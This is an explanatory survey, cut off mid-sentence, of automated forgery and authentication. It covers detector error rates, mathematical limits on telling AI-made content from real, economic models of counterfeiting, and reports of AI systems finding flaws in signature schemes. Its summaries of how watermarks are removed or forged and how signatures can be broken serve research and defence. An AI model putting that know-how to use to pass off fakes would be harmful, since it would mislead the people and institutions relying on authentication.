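# Forgery and authentication when both are automated

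## What forgers and authenticators compete over

Forgery means making a false object, document, recording or claim so that other people will believe it is real. Authentication means checking whether something is genuine. For most of history, both required skilled people, such as the engravers and painters who made forgeries and the examiners who looked for them. Software now does much of the work for both. Generative AI can produce a face, a voice, an invoice or a scientific abstract in seconds, and other programs can compare a face with a passport photo or look up a document number just as quickly.

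It is not obvious which side gains from this. Erokhin and Komendantova (2026), in *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes*, describe the contest over deepfakes (media that AI has generated or altered) as lopsided, because attackers can cheaply produce plausible material in bulk while defenders have to prove authenticity or spot manipulation under uncertainty. Goldfarb and Tucker (2019), in *Digital Economics*, listed cheaper verification among the five main cost reductions that digital technology brings, though they were thinking mainly of online reputation systems and noted that fraudsters use those systems too. Much of the dispute is over whether there is a cost asymmetry, meaning a lasting difference between what it costs to make a convincing fake and what it costs to check one, and which side it favours.

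### Fabrication and verification

Fabrication means making a false item, record or claim that its maker wants others to accept as genuine. Verification means checking whether an item, record or claim is genuine.

An item is genuine only relative to some claim about it. A ten-year-old photograph of a flood is a genuine photograph, but it is false evidence of a flood last night. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a video that reaches a newsroom after several rounds of reposting, perhaps with one part filmed, another part generated and the soundtrack replaced. The useful questions for the newsroom are which parts someone altered, where this version came from, or whether the people shown consented, rather than whether the file is real. Each of those questions needs different evidence.

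### Four ways to check an item

A detector is a person or program that judges an item from its own features alone, such as a connoisseur studying brushwork or a program that scores an image for traces of AI generation. This kind of inspection needs nobody's cooperation, which makes it the only option for much of what circulates online. Its weakness is that the forger can study the same features. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a paper on scientific publishing, summarizes the problem: "Plausibility is what generation produces; reliability is what verification has to check."

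Examiners can rely less on their eye when they compare an item with a trusted reference, something they already know to be genuine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical rules for confirming the identity of people who apply for online accounts with federal agencies. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow a provider to compare the applicant's face with the picture on an identity document or with the picture held by the issuer. The issuer's picture is the better reference, because a forger who puts their own face on a false licence will match the picture on it. NIST's process therefore examines the document before comparing the faces.

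The checker can also ask the issuer, which is the state motor vehicle department for a US driver's licence and the Social Security Administration for a Social Security number. NIST requires providers to confirm an applicant's core details with such a source, or with a regulated one that holds the same information. If the issuer has signed the item digitally, the checker can verify the signature instead of sending a query. An issuer's answer shows only that a record exists, so someone who has stolen a real person's details will pass. Many items, such as a seventeenth-century painting or a bystander's phone video, have no issuer.

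Finally, a checker can test a physical feature that is costly to reproduce, such as a hologram, raised lettering or ink that changes colour with the viewing angle. Older guidance from NIST sorts the security features of identity documents by what the examiner needs to confirm them: sight, touch, special lighting, tilting the document, or specialised equipment. Such a test relies on the feature being hard to manufacture, so a forger who knows exactly what the examiner will look for may still be unable to make it cheaply enough to profit.

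US federal courts use a similar list. Under *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. The rule's examples include the item's appearance and internal patterns, comparison with an authenticated specimen, and proof that a public office holds the record. Under Rule 902, public documents that carry an official seal and signature need no outside evidence of authenticity. Both rules govern only whether the court admits the item, and a jury may still disbelieve it.

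### Signatures, watermarks and provenance records

A digital signature is a code that the signer's software computes from a file and a secret key. Only the holder of the secret key can feasibly make the code, but anyone can use a matching public key to check that it belongs to the file. Changing a single character of the file makes the check fail. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) likens signing to notarization, in that a signature shows that the signer attested to the data but cannot show that the data are accurate. A dishonest signer, or a thief with the key, can produce valid signatures on false statements.

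A watermark is a signal that a system hides in content when generating it, so that software can later recognise the origin. In images the signal is a set of slight changes to the pixels, and in text it is usually a slight bias in word choice. Finding the mark is good evidence that a participating system made the item, although NIST reports that researchers have both removed and forged watermarks. Finding no mark reveals little about an item's origin because, as Jia and colleagues point out, people can run a generator without its marking component, and one service may not recognise another's marks.

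A provenance record is a history of where an item came from and who has held or altered it. For a painting, it may consist of receipts, letters and exhibition catalogues, all of which a forger can fabricate. For a digital photograph, it can be a signed list of edits attached to the file, in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that a valid record does not prove the content true, and that how far to believe it depends on how far one trusts the signer. A record can also be authentic but incomplete, since it covers only the events that somebody entered.

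### Error rates and the base rate

Every check can go wrong in two ways. The false accept rate is the share of fakes that the check passes as genuine, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine items that it rejects. (Studies of detectors usually count "fake" as the positive result, so their "false positive rate" is the false reject rate.) The probability that a rejected item is actually fake depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of fakes among all the items checked.

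Suppose 100,000 items arrive and 100 of them are fake, a base rate of 0.1%. The check catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine items.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 flagged items, only 95, or 8.7%, are fake. An official who treated every flag as proof of forgery would wrongly accuse more than ten honest people for each forger caught. A pass is much more reliable than a flag. One item in 1,000 was fake before the check, compared with about one in 20,000 among the items that passed.

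In general, with base rate $b$, false accept rate $A$ and false reject rate $R$,

$$\text{share of flagged items that are fake} = \frac{b(1-A)}{b(1-A)+(1-b)R}.$$

When fakes are rare, the term with $R$ dominates the denominator. Catching all 100 fakes would raise the share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false reject rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) applies the same arithmetic to software that looks for AI-written essays. A hypothetical detector flags 95% of AI essays and clears 95% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if 1% are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are correct. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) finds the same problem using measured error rates for image detectors. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of a single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with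 13% for an ensemble of several detectors, because the ensemble's false reject rate was 9.4 times as high.

Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs one picks the threshold at which an item is flagged as fake. A stricter threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more genuine items. Schnell shows that moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, and where fakes and genuine items overlap in their features, there is a mathematical limit to how well any detector can do.

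Official standards can be loose. NIST requires software that authenticates photographed identity documents to keep its false accept and false reject rates at or below 10% each. On the 100,000 items above, a product that only just complied would catch 90 fakes and reject 9,990 genuine documents, though real products may do far better.

### What winning could mean

Whether forgers or authenticators are ahead depends on what one counts, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

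One thing forgers and authenticators compete over is the number of fakes accepted, which can rise even as authentication tools improve. If cheap fabrication increases the number of fakes from 100 to 1,000 while better software halves the false accept rate from 5% to 2.5%, the number accepted rises from 5 to 25.

Forgers and authenticators also compete over the cost per correct decision. Suppose the automatic check is nearly free, but a person must review every flagged item at $20 each. The 1,094 reviews cost $21,880, or about $230 for each fake found, and most of the money is spent clearing genuine items. Courts face far larger bills. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, says forensic authentication may require original files, devices, platform records, laboratory analysis and expert testimony. A well-funded institution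 may be able to afford that, but a defence team or a local journalist may not, and the average cost doesn't show who can afford to check at all. In science, the work of checking is also repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* points out that an author structures an argument once, but every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

The remaining measure is the number of genuine items refused. By this measure, a forger can do damage without getting a single fake accepted. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes how the spread of synthetic media lets people dismiss authentic evidence as fake, which raises the reward for denial and delay. Young and colleagues examine a more active version, in which attacks make authentic content look synthetic to verification tools. Overcautious checkers cause the same harm without an attacker.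 *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* argues that requiring full forensic authentication of every digital exhibit would exclude evidence that may be crucial to holding anyone accountable.

No single measure will do by itself. A check that refuses everything accepts no fakes, costs almost nothing to run and is useless.

### Physical and digital evidence

Each forged banknote takes paper, ink and somebody's time, but a forger who has made one convincing video can send out a million copies for almost nothing. Goldfarb and Tucker treat replication at zero cost as a defining feature of digital goods. With generative AI, making a new and different fake now costs little more than copying an old one, so a checker cannot rely on recognising an item that has turned up before. Costs are falling for checkers as well, and working out the balance between the two requires economic models.

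Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the negative of a photograph or a print made from it counts as the original, but for electronically stored information, any printout that accurately reflects the data is an original. Electronic information therefore has no first copy whose paper an examiner could test.

Physical evidence loses its advantage once somebody photographs it. NIST lets trained staff examine a document by sight and touch in person, but only by sight remotely. A remote checker receives only a digital image of a passport, so the cost of manufacturing a physical one no longer protects against forgery. NIST therefore requires remote services to test whether the document is physically present when its image is captured, but concedes that such measures do not stop every attack with forged media.

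Digital evidence has its own advantage, since a stranger anywhere can check a signature on it exactly and at negligible cost. This helps only if someone signed the item, and checking the signature doesn't distinguish an original from a perfect copy.

### Kinds of evidence

The research on this contest comes in several forms, and they answer different questions.

- Mathematical results hold with certainty wherever their assumptions hold. They can show that no detector will ever beat some error rate, but not whether real forgers and real checkers meet the assumptions. NIST makes this reservation about proofs that an adversary can defeat any text watermark.
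- Economic models trace how forgers and checkers respond when costs change. They give directions and conditions; the actual sizes have to come from data.
- In controlled experiments the researchers know which items are fake, so they can measure both error rates. They also choose the base rate, which can flatter a bad detector. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of 36 models on deepfake images, 79% of the images are fake, and a program that called everything fake would be right 79% of the time.
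- Government tests put competing products through the same trial. Erokhin and Komendantova note that developers' own evaluations may not reflect performance in the field, which is the case for neutral testing, and that public tests can lag behind the newest generators.
- Official statistics, such as counts of counterfeit banknotes, come from real use over many years. They include only the fakes that somebody caught.
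- Deployed systems show what a method costs at scale and whether people use it. Their operators seldom know how many fakes got through, and they decide what to publish.
- Case reports give the fullest account of how a fake won acceptance and what exposed it. They say nothing about rates, and a forgery that nobody has discovered leaves no case to report.

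## Mathematical limits on telling fake from real

A detector can examine only the item itself, so its accuracy depends on how much the item's features reveal about its origin. Mathematicians can prove an exact upper limit on that accuracy for any possible detector. Several papers' conclusion that detection of AI-made content must eventually fail also depends on an assumption about how generators will develop, which is much less certain than the mathematical limit.

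### The ceiling on a single item

Suppose every human-written text is a draw from one lottery and every machine-written text a draw from another, and each lottery gives each possible text some probability. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two lotteries are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of texts:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_E \left| P_{\text{machine}}(E) - P_{\text{human}}(E) \right|,$$

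where $E$ can be any set of texts. A TV of 0 means that the lotteries are identical, and a TV of 1 means that no text could come from both. If 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts contained a semicolon, and the two kinds differed in no other way, TV would be 0.1.

Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Coin-tossing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

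$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If TV is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

The formula follows from the definition of TV. The texts that a detector flags form a set, so the share of fakes it flags can exceed the share of genuine texts it flags by at most TV. A detector that flags a share $R$ of genuine texts therefore flags at most $\min(R + \mathrm{TV}, 1)$ of the fakes. AUROC is the average share of fakes flagged as $R$ runs from 0 to 1, so averaging this upper limit over $R$ gives the formula.

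| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes a detector can catch while rejecting 1% of genuine items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The bottom row comes from an example that Sadasivan and colleagues give for plagiarism checks. Even when the two lotteries overlap by only 11%, no detector can catch more than 90% of the fakes at a 1% false reject rate. If one item in 1,000 were fake, only about 8% of the flags from a detector at this limit would be correct, even with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.994.

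The theorem applies beyond language. The two lotteries could produce photographs, or one could produce an author's letters and the other somebody's imitations of them. The theorem doesn't give the value of TV, and nobody has measured it for real prose, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the theorem but thought it too pessimistic for many practical cases. Someone investigating a suspected bot on social media can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts all come from one source and are independent of each other, what matters is the distance between whole collections of posts. That distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, however small TV is for a single post, provided it isn't zero.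 To reach a target AUROC of $a$, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-a},$$

so halving TV quadruples the number of samples.

In the semicolon example, a checker who sees one text and guesses "machine" if it contains a semicolon is right 55% of the time. A checker who sees 100 texts from the same source and guesses "machine" if more than half contain a semicolon is right about 84% of the time. Accuracy rises to about 98% with 400 texts and about 99.9% with 1,000.

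This helps anyone judging an account, a batch of product reviews or a dealer's whole stock, but it doesn't help with a single passport photo or one disputed letter. Such an item is one sample from the distribution that produced it, and examining it repeatedly doesn't provide more samples.

A long text is a partial exception, since its passages can serve as separate samples. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves a version of the result for text made of independent parts, some of them human-like. The chance of error shrinks exponentially with the amount of text multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, where $\alpha$ is the human-like share. A text that is half human-like must therefore be four times as long as one with no human-like parts to give the same assurance. Passages from a real essay share a topic and an author,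 so they are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also cover dependent samples and find that more are needed as the dependence grows. In the extreme case, where every post repeats the first, the additional posts add no evidence.

The argument also assumes that everything in the collection comes from a single source. If an account's owner writes some posts and generates others, the mixture matches neither the human distribution nor the machine one. If every fake arrives under a different name, the checker has no collection to examine.

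TV can also shrink while the checker gathers samples. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that machine text can approach a particular writer's distribution if the imitator has enough of that writer's work. The main term in its bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples the imitator holds. By the $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$ rule, the number of items a detector needs can therefore grow in proportion to the imitator's supply. However, the bound is weak for ordinary prose because it also grows with the square root of the number of possible texts.

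### Genuine items also differ from one another

Both 2023 papers compare one distribution of human text with one of machine text. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) points out that a university marking one essay doesn't know how that student normally writes. Some students, perhaps those working in a second language or in a rigid technical format, may write much like an AI system.

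Suppose that for 10% of students, the total variation distance (TV) between their writing and the machine's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, because the two rates can differ by no more than TV. Across the whole university, that means at least 750 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays. The university could instead cap every student's false reject rate at 1%. If the student closest to the machine has a TV of 0.05, the detector can then catch at most 6% of AI essays.

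Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and the true overlap is unknown. The argument matters because it does not depend on AI improving. A university could face this trade-off even with a mediocre generator and the best possible detector. Samples of each student's earlier work would help the university identify students whose essays it can't judge by style. For those students it would need other evidence, such as drafts or an oral defence, both of which Garland recommends.

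### Whether generators converge on the real thing

The AUROC theorem gives a forecast only if TV shrinks towards zero as generators improve, which Sadasivan and colleagues state as an assumption. They supported it with tests on small neural networks trained on artificial sequences of three symbols, and on four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Larger models came closer to the target in both tests. For GPT-2, however, they merged the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible. Merging words can hide differences between two sources but not create them, so the true distances for GPT-2 may be much larger than the estimates.

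Two papers from 2025 make stronger claims in their titles. One of them, *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025), proves that if a generator's images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class. This is correct but nearly restates its premise, since the total variation distance (TV) between identical distributions is 0.

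Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained image generators on 19 datasets and tested six detectors on the results. The largest detector, once fully trained for the task, was nearly perfect on most of the datasets. Detection was hardest for very simple images, which the generators could reproduce almost exactly, and the smaller detectors also struggled with very varied ones. In a test on one set of medical images, raising the resolution from 32 to 128 pixels a side made every detector highly accurate. The setup favoured the detectors, which trained on output from the same generator they later judged. The generators were also small by commercial standards, so the results show that a gap existed for these models but not how long it will last.

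Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, makes the case for text. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest possible error rate is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$, a standard result that Schnell's paper on essay detectors also uses. Ganie then applies Pinsker's inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{D/2},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that language models learn to reduce during training. If $D$ falls to zero, TV does too, and the best detector is wrong half the time.

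The inequality is sound, but it helps the argument only when $D$ is very small for a whole text. Because $D$ adds up from word to word, an average mismatch of 0.01 per word comes to 3 over a 300-word passage. The inequality then limits TV to at most 1.22, which is no restriction because TV cannot exceed 1. A model can therefore be very close to human writing at each word and still leave plenty of evidence in a page. Ganie also proposes an "uncertainty relation" between content and style, but bases it on an analogy with Heisenberg's principle and doesn't derive it.

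The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant seems to move its writing away from ordinary human prose. Before this step, called post-training, the model is a base model, which has learned only to continue text, much of it human-written. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how base and post-trained versions of various models continued the same human-written openings. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' output and 9.2% of the base models'. The post-trained text also shared fewer long runs of words with a large collection of writing from before 2023.

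Pangram's 9.2% figure may only show that one detector handles base-model text badly, and it doesn't prove that such text is indistinguishable from human writing. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) also finds post-trained text easier to detect, but its detector, which had trained on examples from every version, still classified base-model text with 97.33% accuracy.

So the forecast does not follow from the theorem, and current assistants do not support it. Detectors are not guaranteed to work either. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) notes that nothing prevents a generator's distribution from coming arbitrarily close to the natural one. A developer who cared more about passing as human than about being helpful could train a generator to do this.

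### What watermarks can and cannot guarantee

A watermark deliberately makes the distribution of generated text differ from that of human text, in a way that a checker with the generator's secret key can test for. Tewari explains that such a test can have proven error rates and stay reliable as generators improve, because the signal doesn't depend on the generator's mistakes. In terms of the AUROC theorem, the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked text and human text can be close to 1.

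The ceiling applies again once somebody rewrites the marked text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the bound. The share of rewritten texts in which a checker finds the mark can be no greater than its false reject rate (the share of human texts in which it wrongly finds the mark) plus TV, which is now the distance between rewritten and human text. If that distance is 0.05 and the false reject rate is 1%, the checker finds the mark in at most 6% of rewritten texts. A mark that survived very human-like rewriting would also have to appear in a lot of human writing.

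Zhang and co-authors proved a more general result in 2024, which *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates. They assume that an attacker can judge the quality of an output and make random changes that preserve that quality, and that after enough changes, the distribution of possible outputs no longer depends on the starting output. The final output then carries no more trace of the key than unmarked content does, so a detector that rarely flags unmarked content will rarely flag it. The theorem covers every possible watermarking scheme. How much it matters in practice depends on the empirical questions of how many changes an attacker needs and how well the attacker can judge quality.

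*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) shows that if an attacker effectively randomises more than half of the bits that encode a mark, no watermarking scheme can be both sound (it rarely finds a mark in unmarked content) and robust (the mark survives). This limit rules out a mark that nobody can remove, but it doesn't affect how reliable marks are in unaltered content.

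Forging a watermark is a separate problem. Someone who can add a company's watermark to a hateful text can make the company appear to have produced it. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) defines a watermark as unforgeable if nobody without the key can feasibly produce content that passes the check, apart from content that the marked model itself supplied. The paper reports that widely used schemes lack this property. In its tests against ordinary single-key watermarks, forgers succeeded up to 87% of the time.

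Their defence gives the generator several keys. It picks one at random for each answer, and the checker accepts content only if exactly one key matches. For forgers who can't sort the samples they collect by key, and provided the keys match or fail independently of each other, the chance of success with $r$ keys is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)^{r-1}.$$

Four keys guarantee that an attacker succeeds at most 42% of the time. Adding more keys helps only a little, because the limit never falls below about 37%. Attackers' measured success with four keys was sometimes as low as 1%, but those figures cover only the attacks that Aremu and colleagues tried.

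Robustness also conflicts with unforgeability. A robust watermark survives small edits, including ones that reverse the meaning of a sentence. The edited text still passes the check even though the model never generated it, so it is a forgery under the strict definition.

### Why signatures favour the checker

Digital signatures resolve this conflict by giving up robustness, since any change to a file makes the check fail. Schnell describes a signed record as extra evidence that accompanies the text, so the checker no longer has to infer the text's origin from its style. Genuine signed files always pass, and files that a forger can feasibly produce without the key almost never do. The distance between the two groups is therefore close to 1, even if their prose is identical.

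Whether a digital signature can be forged depends on the forger's computing power. A signer publishes a public key, which mathematically determines the secret key, so a forger with unlimited computing power could always find it. 胡 (2026), in *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？*, an article from the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, explains this for ECDSA, the signature scheme that most blockchains use. Calculating the public key from the secret key is easy, but recovering the secret key from the public one requires solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody has published a practical method on existing computers.

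Forging a signature takes more computation than checking one, and a signer can widen the gap. Each extra bit of security strength doubles the forger's work and adds very little to the checker's. Detectors have no equivalent setting. But nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, and such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, the central open question of computer science. Signatures also fail if someone steals the secret key.

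AI systems began to test these assumptions in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for about 60 hours on a scheme that had survived two years of expert review. On the smallest test version, the attack reduces the number of steps needed to find the secret key from about $2^{64}$ to about $2^{38}$, or 67 million times fewer. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported that this took 3 hours 42 minutes on one 96-core server. No production system used HAWK, the attack did not extend to the other signature schemes NIST was considering, and HAWK's designers later withdrew it.

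In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had cut the cost of forging signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys. RSA is one of the oldest signature methods, and keys of that length are still used only in legacy systems. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so the affected signers can restore their advantage over forgers by using a longer key.

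The security of ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, is less clear. In October Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that AI might break it within months. Yehuda Lindell, who leads the cryptography team at the exchange Coinbase, called it irresponsible to say so without evidence and said he knew of no sign that anyone had broken elliptic-curve cryptography. He still favoured long-term precautions, such as combining several algorithms.

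*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that unreleased models had found cryptographic weaknesses. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms or say what an attack would cost. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of ECDSA key in website certificates in March 2027, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that ECDSA is affected.

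If a signature scheme fails, its users may not notice. Anyone who can calculate a secret key can sign as its owner, and the forged signatures pass the same check as genuine ones.

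## Economic models of counterfeiting and checking

A forger decides how much to spend on the quality of a fake, which the mathematical limits on detection treat as fixed, and the recipient decides how closely to look. Each decision depends on the other, so making forging cheaper or checking easier changes how both sides behave. Economists have studied this mostly for banknotes. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, modeled these decisions and used the model to explain US Secret Service records of counterfeit dollars.

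### How forgers and receivers respond to each other

Anyone in the model can become a forger. A forger chooses a quality $q$, spends $c(q)$ to achieve it, and expects to produce $x$ notes with a face value of $\Delta$ each. Forgers also expect a legal loss $\ell$, because the police eventually catch all of them.

Everyone else receives notes and later spends them. A receiver examines each note before accepting it and notices a fake with probability $v$, the catch rate, which is one minus the false accept rate. The effort this takes is

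$$e = q\,\chi(v),$$

where $\chi(v)$ rises more and more steeply as $v$ increases. If fakes become twice as good, catching the same share of them takes twice the effort.

A fraction $f(v)$ of the forger's notes passes into circulation, and a higher catch rate makes that fraction smaller. As long as forging is profitable, more people take it up. Fakes become more common, receivers look harder and fewer fakes pass, until forgers' expected profit is zero:

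$$\Delta\,x\,f(v) = c(q) + \ell.$$

The left side is the value of the notes a forger passes, and the right side is the cost of forging. Forgers also choose the most profitable quality, which gives a second equation, and the two equations together determine $q$ and $v$. Neither equation contains the share of fakes among the notes people are offered, because forgers spend notes but never accept them.

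That share, $\kappa$, depends on the receivers. A receiver loses money only if the note is fake, the receiver misses it, and the next person or bank to handle it does not. If $\delta(v)$ is the probability that the next holder discovers a fake, the receiver chooses the effort that minimises

$$e + \kappa\,(1-v)\,\delta(v)\,\Delta.$$

Receivers therefore look harder when fakes are common and when the note is worth a lot. They also look harder when other people do, since a fake they miss is then more difficult to pass on. At the best level of effort, the cost of catching slightly more fakes equals the loss avoided, so

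$$\kappa = \frac{q\,\chi'(v)}{\delta(v)\,\Delta}.$$

The numerator is the marginal cost of checking, meaning the extra effort needed to raise the catch rate a little.

These models derive the base rate of fakes, which the arithmetic of error rates took as given. Forgers' costs determine how often fakes must fail before forging becomes unprofitable, and the share of fakes settles at the level that makes it worthwhile for receivers to check that carefully. If fakes were any rarer, receivers would check less carefully and new forgers would enter. Because checking takes effort, it can keep fakes of notes worth forging rare but cannot eliminate them.

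### What makes fakes more or less common

Under Quercioli and Smith's Theorem 2, the share of fakes and the effort receivers spend both fall if checking becomes cheaper. If forging becomes cheaper, the share of fakes rises, their quality improves and receivers have to work harder.

Heavier legal penalties make fakes rarer, but they also lower the catch rate, because people relax when the law deters forgers for them.

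A higher face value attracts better fakes, but it also makes receivers check more carefully. Their effort rises proportionately faster than the quality of the fakes, so they catch a larger share of them. The share of notes that are fake approaches zero at both very low and very high face values. Counterfeiting very low-value notes isn't worth the legal risk, and for very high-value notes even a tiny share of fakes is enough to make people check carefully.

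### A worked example

Quercioli and Smith illustrate the model with simple cost functions. Let quality cost $q^2$, let checking take effort $qv^2$, and suppose the police seize no notes before they circulate, so that $f(v) = 1-v$. Each forger makes two notes and expects a legal loss of 10. The zero-profit condition and the condition for the best quality are then

$$2\Delta(1-v) = q^2 + 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2q^2 = \Delta v,$$

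with the solution

$$v = 0.8\left(1-\frac{5}{\Delta}\right), \qquad q^2 = 0.4\,(\Delta-5).$$

For a note worth 20, the catch rate is 0.6. A forger with two notes therefore passes, on average, 40% of their combined value of 40. This brings in 16, which exactly covers the 6 spent on quality and the legal loss of 10.

To find the share of fakes, one also needs the chance that the next holder discovers a fake. The paper's plots assume that a note goes to a bank in a quarter of transactions and that banks catch 80% of fakes, which makes the chance 0.65. Fakes are then 22.6% of the 20-value notes that people are offered. In the United States the share was about one in 10,000, so the example is useful for comparing cases and not for predicting levels. (The plots' caption gives exponents of 5 and 3 for the two cost functions, but these do not produce the 80% ceiling on the catch rate that the plots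 show. Exponents of 2, as used here, do.)

In one economic model of counterfeiting, nobody forges notes worth 5 or less. The share of fakes peaks at about 24% for notes worth between 13 and 14, and falls to 12% for notes worth 100. Fakes of notes worth 100 are two and a half times as good as fakes of notes worth 20, but receivers still catch 76% of them.

The next table keeps the value at 20 and changes the technology.

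| | Quality of fakes | Checking effort per note | Catch rate | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.4 | 0.88 | 60% | 23% |
| The same outlay buys twice the quality | 4.9 | 1.76 | 60% | 45% |
| Checking also becomes half as costly | 4.9 | 0.88 | 60% | 23% |
| Starting point, but ten times as many notes per forger | 8.8 | 5.37 | 78% | 88% |

When forgers' tools double in power, forgers still spend 6 on quality and need to pass 40% of their notes to break even, so the catch rate stays at 60%. But catching 60% of the better fakes takes twice the effort, and receivers make that effort only if fakes are twice as common. If better tools then halve the cost of checking, effort and the share of fakes return to their original levels, although the fakes remain twice as good.

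If checking became cheaper and nothing else changed, the share of fakes would halve to 11%. Under the theorem, the catch rate also rises and the quality of fakes falls, but neither changes in this example because a uniform cut in the cost of checking does not affect which quality is most profitable. Someone who judged a new checking tool by its catch rate alone would therefore miss the drop in fakes.

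The last row of the table is closer to digital forgery. A forger in the model pays for quality once, regardless of the number of copies, so making more copies spreads that cost and the legal loss over more sales. Forgers can then afford much better fakes. Receivers respond by catching 78% of the fakes, but most of the notes are still fake.

### Whether relative cost decides the outcome

If forgers can produce $n$ times the quality for the same outlay and checking takes $1/m$ of the effort, the share of fakes in the model changes by a factor of $n/m$. AI could therefore make forgery much cheaper without making fakes more common, as long as it reduced the effort of checking by the same factor.

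Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the two costs will not fall together. Their subject is AI's work in general, of which deliberate fakes are a small part. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result:

$$\text{cost to automate} = \frac{\text{complexity of the task}}{\text{computing power}\times\text{stock of knowledge}}$$

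$$\text{cost to verify} = \frac{\text{expert's wage}\times\text{time until errors show}}{\text{expert's experience}}$$

More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of verifying the result. Automation may raise the cost of verification, because people who no longer do routine work gain less of the experience that makes them good at checking. Firms verify a task only if doing so costs less than they are willing to pay for safety, so the share of unverified output grows.

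The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people do the verifying. Catalini and colleagues also consider letting AI check AI, in which case the cost of verification falls with computing power too. They object that the two systems may miss the same errors, so output would look verified without being reliable. They also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to produce. Whether the costs diverge therefore depends on the kind of item and cannot be determined from the formulas.

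The volume of material matters as well as the ratio of costs. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* argues that scientific filtering is sustainable only while the work of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the community's capacity. If submissions to a journal triple and the work of checking each one halves, the total work still rises by half. Banknotes avoid this problem because every note has its own recipient to examine it, whereas an institution must check everything people send it.

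Better fakes can also cause people to stop checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) uses a simple condition, in which checking continues only while

$$g\,\Delta q > c_v,$$

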